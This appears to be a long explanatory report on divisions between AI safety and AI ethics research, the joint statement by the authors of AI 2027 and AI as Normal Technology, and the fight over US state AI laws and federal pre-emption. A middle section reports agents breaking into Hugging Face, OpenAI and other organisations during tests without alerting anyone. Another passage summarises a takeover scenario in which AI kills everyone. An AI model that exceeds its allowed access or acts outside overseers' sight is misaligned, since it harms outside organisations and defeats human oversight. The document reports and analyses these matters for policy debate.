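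Respondents rated lack of time as the greatest barrier, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of money at 2.3. Worries about their careers averaged 0.9. One interviewee estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had designed a $300,000 study of people working with AI but had to abandon it after losing a grant.

Researchers' training also affects how much they collaborate. Technical researchers reported less collaboration across disciplines than researchers in governance or in sociotechnical work, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. Some students' supervisors opposed research with human participants, and one theoretical researcher avoided it for fear that colleagues would dismiss it as "'woman' research". One doctoral student, whose supervisor mainly wanted better benchmark scores, was trying to "shoehorn in" other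 questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

Respondents from different disciplines mostly agreed about how serious four risks were, including human extinction and the loss of skills through reliance on AI, although governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent. This suggests that some of the fields' neglect of each other's work has little to do with beliefs about the risks. However, Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists partly to bring the fields together, and people with no interest in the other field were unlikely to attend. Respondents did disagree about methods. Technical researchers valued studies with human participants less than sociotechnical researchers did, and one thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. People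 who distrust a field's evidence are less likely to read its papers.

Venues probably reinforce these habits. A researcher who publishes at FAccT will meet few people who publish on LessWrong. IASEAI is an attempt to change this, but Roytburg and Miller point out that its call for papers still puts safety and ethics topics into separate tracks. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said the safety groups there "have money and presence", and another thought this year's attempts to bridge the two fields had not quite worked. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint sessions with reviewers from both fields and propose shared benchmarks, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly.

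The two fields also draw on different funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Concerns closer to AI ethics have a separate, smaller source of funding. Ten other foundations have promised $500 million over five years through Humanity AI for work on subjects such as democracy, labour and education, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The first grants from Humanity AI's pooled fund gave $8 million to 12 organisations, and another $10 million is set aside for an open call, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

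Both programmes pay for more than research, and both fields have other funders, so these sums don't show how much each research field receives. But someone who wants to study discrimination and loss of control together may have to present the project as one or the other to get a grant. It is unknown whether this keeps researchers in the two fields from working together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding among the questions their study leaves open.

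They don't want every paper to try to connect the two fields. They think some disagreements reflect a legitimate variety of values that a healthy field should preserve, and that bridging could sometimes weaken AI governance, in which case confrontation or separate work might be more useful. Separate work also lets people specialise. Someone proving that a learning algorithm resists tampering doesn't need to discuss data workers' pay. Ignoring each other's papers does more harm when researchers in both fields are trying to protect users of the same model, because a safeguard that one group recommends may undo the other's without either group noticing.

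## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, two groups published incompatible accounts of where AI was heading. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a scenario in which AI overtakes humanity within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its main effects to take decades. That November, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland joined Narayanan and Kapoor in publishing eleven points of agreement, six of them about policy.

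Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, belongs to the AI safety community. Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to classify because their previous project, AI Snake Oil, dealt with the present effects of AI, but they also write about catastrophes and how to prepare for them.

### A feedback loop or a long chain

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company that trains AI systems to write code better than any person and then uses them for AI research. Each generation helps build a better one in less time. By the end of 2027 the company has a superintelligence, and its managers must decide whether to trust a system whose goals they can't check. In one ending they continue in order to stay ahead of China, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other they slow down and keep control. Even when the scenario came out, its writers' median forecasts for AI that can do virtually everything people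 can do were later than 2027. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and Larsen's and Lifland's was 2031.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long series of steps between an invention and its effects. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to accommodate them. A more capable model speeds up only some of these steps. Their evidence includes about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether an offender will commit another crime. Most of this software uses simple, decades-old statistical techniques, largely because it is harder to ensure that complex models are safe.

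*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The software example does look narrow. A court has to approve a tool before its judges rely on it, but an office worker who asks a chatbot for help may not need anyone's approval.

Alexander thinks the dispute depends mainly on whether AI can speed up its own improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly mentioned this possibility in their essay. In September 2025, they explained in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also pointed to a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo tried to predict the years up to 2026. He was strikingly accurate about the technology but, as he later conceded, mostly wrong about its effects on society.

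Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can find a middle position by taking some assumptions from each side, because each side's assumptions support one another. For example, the *AI 2027* team kept asking them to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 and considered it a weakness that they wouldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are useful only to someone who already believes the technology determines what happens.

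### Restricting development or building resilience

These pictures lead to a disagreement about what governments should do. If the danger arises within months inside one company, hospitals and banks would not have time to adapt, so governments have to act before the company trains the dangerous system, by slowing its work or limiting who may do such work. If the danger arises as people put AI to use over decades, governments will have many chances to intervene and can concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, repairing software flaws faster protects a hospital from attackers whether or not they use AI.

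Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies, would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restriction would increase inequality, and a flaw in one of those models could affect everyone who depended on it. In principle, one could calculate how probable superintelligence must be for restriction to be worth these harms, but Narayanan and Kapoor haven't tried to put probabilities on their predictions. They prefer measures that help in either case.

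The two sides also disagree about how difficult AI is to control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control an AI system even if its goals are wrong, for example by limiting what it can access. They don't think this requires a scientific breakthrough. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland accept this for weaker systems but expect such controls to fail against AI much more capable than its overseers.

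### How the statement came about

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. The participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, based on conversations there and elsewhere, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

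As in FRI's debate, differing expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement. But Carlini's group also asked what its members could recommend together. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that September that common ground on policy mattered more than shared beliefs. They expected even the relatively easy measures to be very hard to put into practice.

Much of the agreement on forecasts depends on the definition of "strong AGI", which the signatories use to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They all think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that, in that case, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. None of the signatories thought strong AGI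 was likely before 2029. By November 2025 the *AI 2027* team had pushed their median dates later, to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

On policy they agreed that:

- Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and have other defences ready.
- Current AI systems must not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
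- The law should require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers should have more protection.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- It is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy.
- A secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI without outsiders knowing, would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

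The statement spans a wide range of forecasts, but none of its eleven points deals with discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of data workers, which make up much of what AI ethics researchers study.

### Shared policies and separate reasons

The last point on the list is a clear example of an incompletely theorized agreement. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion because they expect automated research to produce very rapid gains. Narayanan and Kapoor think a lack of real-world data and other obstacles would probably slow those gains. They still object to secrecy, because the public needs to know about safety incidents and test results even if AI never improves itself. Both sides can therefore want information to leave the companies quickly without agreeing about self-improvement.

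The two sides also support alignment research for different reasons. The *AI 2027* team considers it essential because they expect every other safeguard to fail against a superhuman system, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it one of several useful protections. Both would support a research grant, but they might disagree about its size. If a government had to choose between alignment research and better defences for hospitals, the *AI 2027* team would have much more reason to choose alignment.

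An agreement like this could break down over the rule about critical systems. The *AI 2027* team think it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or under adequate control, which they say is a long way off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. If a company produced convincing evidence that its system was safe, the *AI 2027* team might want to relax the rule while Narayanan and Kapoor still wanted people in charge.

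The signatories partly avoid the vagueness that Stix and Maas warned against. For example, they say that auditors should test models during training, which many companies might resist. But they don't say who would choose the auditors, which models the duty would cover, or what would happen if a model failed, so the five signatories could agree on the list and still oppose one another over a bill.

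### A forecast that lasted less than a year

The signatories thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would beat human experts on all the benchmarks that leading companies used in 2025. They also said they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. It might get lost on the page, fail to book anything and then claim to have finished. Both could happen because a system can do well on average and still sometimes fail in ways no travel agent would.

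Another of their forecasts, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already proved wrong in October 2026, when OpenAI's models found new mathematical proofs, although people still chose the problems. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI (October 2026) published a computer-checked version of the proof with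 *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

Both sides had made this mistake, including the side known for expecting too much. The mistake doesn't directly refute *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts slow effects on society even if capabilities advance quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough announced the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. That is consistent, but it means that the most dramatic news about AI can't count for much against their view, and evidence about slow social change takes years to collect. They did make two predictions about capabilities that people can check sooner: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

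Most of the policy agreement did not depend on the forecasts, because the signatories recommended actions they considered sensible in any future. Independent audits, for example, are at least as useful if AI is making discoveries in 2026 as they would be if it started in 2036. Faster progress also strengthens the case for government expertise, because officials have less time to acquire it.

The point about spreading AI through the economy is less secure. The *AI 2027* team could support it because they expected AI to behave like other technologies until strong AGI arrived, which they thought was probably some years away. If they came to expect strong AGI next year, they would have more reason to worry about how many businesses were giving AI agents access to their systems. They would also find the whole list less adequate. If superintelligence is expected in 2035, there is time to begin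 with audits and see what they reveal, but somebody who expects it in 2027 will probably want a halt as well.

### Agents break out and a researcher resigns

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* reports that swarms of agents worked together without alerting anyone and also hacked OpenAI itself. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of its model Claude had compromised three other organisations. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that a configuration error had given Claude internet access. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards, according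 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

These incidents challenge one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main claims, that risks materialise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it. The agents attacked outside companies while their developers were still testing them. Resilience would have helped, since better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped the attack, but a policy that begins at deployment would have come too late. The configuration error supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is easy, because it was an ordinary mistake that engineers know how to prevent. It is less reassuring that one of the most safety-conscious companies in the industry made it while testing a system for dangerous abilities.

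After the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The public paid little attention until 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts. According to The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon hoped American companies would agree to pace their work, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

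Within days, the heads of the companies asked for something similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI models to improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the effort. But a slowdown would be hard to arrange, according to a *New York Times* report in *The Irish Times*, because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, a private agreement between competitors might break antitrust law, and Chinese companies might catch up. At the end of the month, several companies instead signed the voluntary safety standards at the White House.

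People who don't believe in superintelligence could also want intervention. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the companies' commitment to building superintelligence makes them incapable of behaving responsibly. His conclusion is close to Coxon's, although he rejects Coxon's main premise.

### Gebru, Bender and the charge of regulatory capture

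Two days after the White House ceremony, Goodman (2026) interviewed Timnit Gebru about the industry in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Gebru said that executives were advertising faulty and unreliable systems as superintelligent, and lobbying to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In a later interview with CNN, she objected to treating AI mainly as a national security issue. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* summarises her concern that this takes decisions out of public debate and pushes discrimination into the background.

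Gebru also suspects that OpenAI uses its mathematical results to impress people who can't judge them and to spread a false story about superintelligence. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* reports her complaint that politicians draft laws from press releases without asking mathematicians. The results are genuine, but they don't show whether a system that proves theorems will soon be able to take over the world, and she is right that nobody can answer that from a press release.

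Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* but did not sign the joint statement, answers the charge of corporate capture in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also points out that the executives gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. Mowshowitz adds, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, that the companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction, which suggests that the warnings are not marketing.

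This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence about who will benefit from the resulting rules. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker objects that a slowdown arranged by a few large companies would let them set the pace for everyone else. She doesn't consider extinction a credible risk, and she doubts that a slowdown would do much, since people can already use very capable models.

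Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", complained about whose expertise counted in the news coverage. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, journalists treated people in the industry with awe and either ignored critics or presented them only as sceptics. Coxon certainly knew how companies train models, which gave him relevant evidence about how they behave, but not necessarily about how probable extinction is or how AI affects people outside the industry.

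### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed and what they kept

After Coxon's resignation, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter on how broad a coalition AI safety should be. In it, they rejected both explanations of the warnings. They think the people predicting extinction are sincere but wrong, and that their warnings are counterproductive. They side with Alexander against Gebru on sincerity, but their view of extinction is closer to Gebru's.

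Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with the AI safety community that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, and they credit effective altruists with having shown this for pandemics. A 2019 report put adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, and even after COVID-19 governments provided only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because hardly anyone in that field studies how failures could spread across the internet. They found Amodei's warning that swarms of agents might take over the entire internet somewhat exaggerated but worth investigating. However, they object to the habit of turning such problems into questions of alignment. In their view, AI amplifies weaknesses that society already has, so governments should repair those weaknesses.

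They complain that extinction gets attention that better-grounded dangers don't. The summer's hacking incidents produced a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation produced an enormous number. This resembles the distraction argument, but they also say that hacks are in the news every day, that these ones did no known harm to ordinary people, and that the public rarely thinks about AI. In Gallup's polls, about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem. The incidents might therefore have received little coverage even if Coxon hadn't resigned.

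AI was also becoming more important to voters as they wrote. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that its importance had grown as much in one week as in the whole previous year. It still ranked fairly low, at 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Gallup's figure probably understates how much people care about AI, because an issue can matter to many voters without being the one they name first.

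In November 2026 the two men founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by two questions: whether AI could transform society, and whether institutions will limit how fast it does so. They answer yes to both. They think many AI executives ignore the limits, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing the technology. Other people recognise the limits but want to protect existing institutions from change. For example, AI may discover drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. An executive may overlook the trials, and a defender of the present system may only point them out. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether the trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

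Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position on self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the subject barely needed mentioning, but measuring progress towards it is now first on STABL's research agenda. They still expect a large gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as proofs, and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers on their own, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Stronger models have come out since, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly. Both sides would take the results seriously, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already acknowledged in 2025 that successful self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

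Neither side appears to have withdrawn its support for the policies they jointly endorsed in November 2025. Both still have reasons to want independent audits, early disclosure of incidents, protection for whistleblowers, expert staff in government and a ban on AI control of critical systems. In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors also asked for mandatory disclosure, but they wanted companies to reveal their training data, while the joint statement concentrates on safety measures. The voluntary White House standards fall short of both demands.

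The two sides still disagree about whether to slow the development of more capable AI. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they expect capable models to remain widely available and want policy to centre on resilience. Anyone who finds *AI 2027* plausible would think resilience comes too late once a superintelligence exists. Even if both sides accepted a one-year pause, they would probably disagree about how to use it. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland would have most reason to spend the time on alignment, while Narayanan and Kapoor would want hospitals, banks and software companies to repair their defences.

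## State AI laws in the United States and the fight over federal pre-emption

The signatories of the 2025 joint statement could ask for independent audits and leave the details open, but legislators have to decide them. In the United States, state legislators have done so more often than Congress, which still has not passed a comprehensive AI law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Since 2025, the AI industry and its allies in Washington have sought federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws. Organisations from both the AI ethics and AI safety camps have opposed it together.

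### SB 1047 and the objections to it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The groups behind it included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth organisation now called Encode AI. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

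Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, two groups not known for concern about rogue AI. Anthropic first asked for changes, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. AI ethics researchers were much less visible as a group, though some of the objections to the bill resembled their own.

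LeCun said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk, so he would have disliked almost any version of it. Most advocates of open-source AI objected on practical grounds. Anyone can download and modify an open model, so its developer can't foresee every use of it or switch off every copy. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but developers still feared liability for what strangers did with other copies. Ng wanted legislators to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that spring that safety is not a property of a model, since the same email can be marketing or fraud depending on who sends it.

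The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li shared the worry about open models, but she also complained in *Fortune* that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. This objection is partly normative, because it concerns which harms deserve a law first. But it is a weak reason to reject a bill, because the legislature can address other harms in separate laws, and California enacted several on deepfakes that same September.

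Both chambers passed SB 1047 by about three to one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost without considering where people used them. The bill would not have covered a small model that helps decide who gets medical care. His stated reasons were mostly pragmatic and left room for another attempt.

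### What SB 53 left out

Newsom asked Li and two other experts to lead a study of how to govern the most advanced models. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Developers must follow the safety framework they publish |
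| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Newsom and Anthropic were the most important converts to SB 53. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the company would have preferred a federal law but did not expect the development of powerful AI to pause until Washington acted. The changes that made SB 53 acceptable mostly removed obligations. Developers no longer had to convince a court that they had taken reasonable care. They only had to describe their precautions and follow them, and several large companies were already publishing such descriptions voluntarily.

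One possible reason for the wider support is that SB 53 doesn't require its supporters to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Disclosure is cheap, so even someone who puts the chance very low can support it, just as a cheap testing programme could satisfy most of the sceptics in FRI's debate. Supporters do have to accept the law's focus on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under that definition, a company would not have to report that its hiring software rejected every female applicant.

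Another California law, AB 2013, is less tied to a particular kind of risk. It requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. An illustrator can use a summary to look for copied work, a researcher to look for sources of bias, and someone worried about biological weapons to look for dangerous data.

Transparency requirements do not guarantee agreement, however. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. A House committee approved his bill without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then wrote to the Republican leader in the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill failed in the Senate. The administration objected to states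 making rules at all, so milder duties would not have met that objection.

### A ten-year ban

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Five days after a committee approved the provision, 141 organisations asked Congress to reject it. Their letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (National Consumer Law Center, 2025), mentions biased medical decisions, sexual deepfakes, rents set by algorithms, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Gebru's institute DAIR signed it, as did Encode AI, which had helped write a bill about catastrophes. Other signatories included Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Service Employees International Union, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns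 for AI safety laws. The signatories wrote that they would undoubtedly disagree about other parts of the budget but were "united" against this one.

This is a clear example of an incompletely theorized agreement, because the opponents could all want the provision removed without sharing each other's reasons. The Senate Commerce Committee published a page called *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, which includes Amodei's argument that AI might fundamentally change the world within two years, so states should not be restricted for ten. On a companion page, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the Leadership Conference warns that people would have no redress when an automated system denied them life-saving care.

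Shortly before the vote, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety, among others. But the exemption would have covered a law only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Laws that restrain AI are meant to burden it, so the exemption might have protected very little. The AFL-CIO (2025), the main federation of American unions, told senators that the compromise was "dangerously worse" than the original. Blackburn soon withdrew from the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

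That vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, also voted to remove it once he had lost. The failure of an offer made to one part of the coalition is a better sign of the coalition's strength. But it is weak evidence of solidarity, because the offer was poor and child-safety groups had good reasons of their own to refuse it.

### Offers to parts of the coalition

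Supporters of pre-emption tried again in the autumn through the annual defence bill. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, coordinated a protest letter from more than 250 organisations. Republican governors and members of Congress also objected. In December the House Republican leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

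On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, and asked his advisers to draft a national law that would leave states' child-safety rules alone. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) points out that a president cannot pre-empt state law by order. In March 2026 Blackburn proposed a bill that combined pre-emption with protection for children, artists and conservative speech (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). By then House Republicans also hoped to attach pre-emption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Each of these plans offered child-safety groups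 something they wanted, but none became law.

The order may still have had some effect. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits cannot fully explain the change, since Polis had doubted the original law from the day he signed it.

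Two months later Illinois enacted SB 315, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, which Anthropic had supported early on (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). New York had already passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The coalition was defending the states' right to legislate, but the new state laws in 2026 did more for AI safety than for AI ethics.

### A federal offer to the safety groups

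On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, but could still have regulated how people used the models.

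This was the first federal proposal to offer much to people worried about catastrophe. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it did not justify overriding the states. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called pre-emption a "generational mistake". The leaders of two unions gave the proposal a "hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. Some conservatives also opposed pre-emption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

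In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), more than 100 signatories, including the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that nobody can separate the development of AI from its use. A state that forbids chatbots to explain how to build a bioweapon, or lending models to discriminate by race, is in effect telling companies to train them differently. Companies could therefore claim in court that almost any rule about an AI system's behaviour was a rule about development, and a state with a small legal budget might give up before a judge decided. The argument goes a little too far, because a bank can comply with a lending law by declining to use a biased model, but it gave both camps the same practical reason to oppose the draft.

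The draft did not treat their laws equally, however. Trahan's office said that it would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with national versions, but listed AB 2013, the law on training data, only as pre-empted. In 2023 Gebru and her co-authors had asked for companies to disclose their training data. People who wanted this disclosure stood to lose a state law, while those most worried about catastrophe would have had their state laws replaced by federal ones.

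Industry groups also had a serious argument. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, told a panel in December that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He thought such inconsistencies were hardest on small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The Demand Progress signatories replied that very few of the state laws regulate AI companies and that legislators had deliberately made those few compatible. That seems right for the safety laws, which closely resemble one another, but it doesn't address Schruers's example.

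### The FRONTIER Act divides opinion

Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed their proposal. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, deals only with the most advanced models. Companies that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years would have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the government. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use, at first for up to 45 days.

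According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states could no longer impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. They would keep their laws protecting children, their rules for businesses that use AI, and laws that apply to everyone. Most of what the unions, civil-rights groups and parents' organisations had been defending was therefore safe, at least on paper, and the state laws at risk were the ones that AI safety groups had campaigned for.

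Several of those groups thought the exchange might be worth it. In *What They're Saying*, a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the bill the best on AI safety ever introduced anywhere. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI calls it "very much a step in the right direction", with important problems still to fix. Two months earlier, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute, Greenpeace and the American Federation of Teachers had signed a letter, organised by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), urging Trahan to reject any deal that pre-empted state laws. Evidently, either Encode AI had not meant to rule out every such deal, or it changed its mind once it saw the terms.

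Trahan's office says a broad coalition has praised the bill, but it quotes no union or civil-rights organisation. This doesn't prove that those groups opposed it. They may have cared less about it now that their own laws were mostly safe.

Safety groups did not all agree either. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objects that state laws would lapse at once, while the market of private verifiers meant to replace them would take years to develop. He also objects that pre-emption would be permanent, when the June draft had limited it to three years. And he questions whether companies should judge for themselves if a risky model is worth releasing. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying that test means taking a side in the moral dispute about whose lives count, since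 a developer who counts future generations would have to demand far better safeguards than one who counts only present customers.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own safety bill. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to outside evaluation. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could act, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also override state laws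 on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

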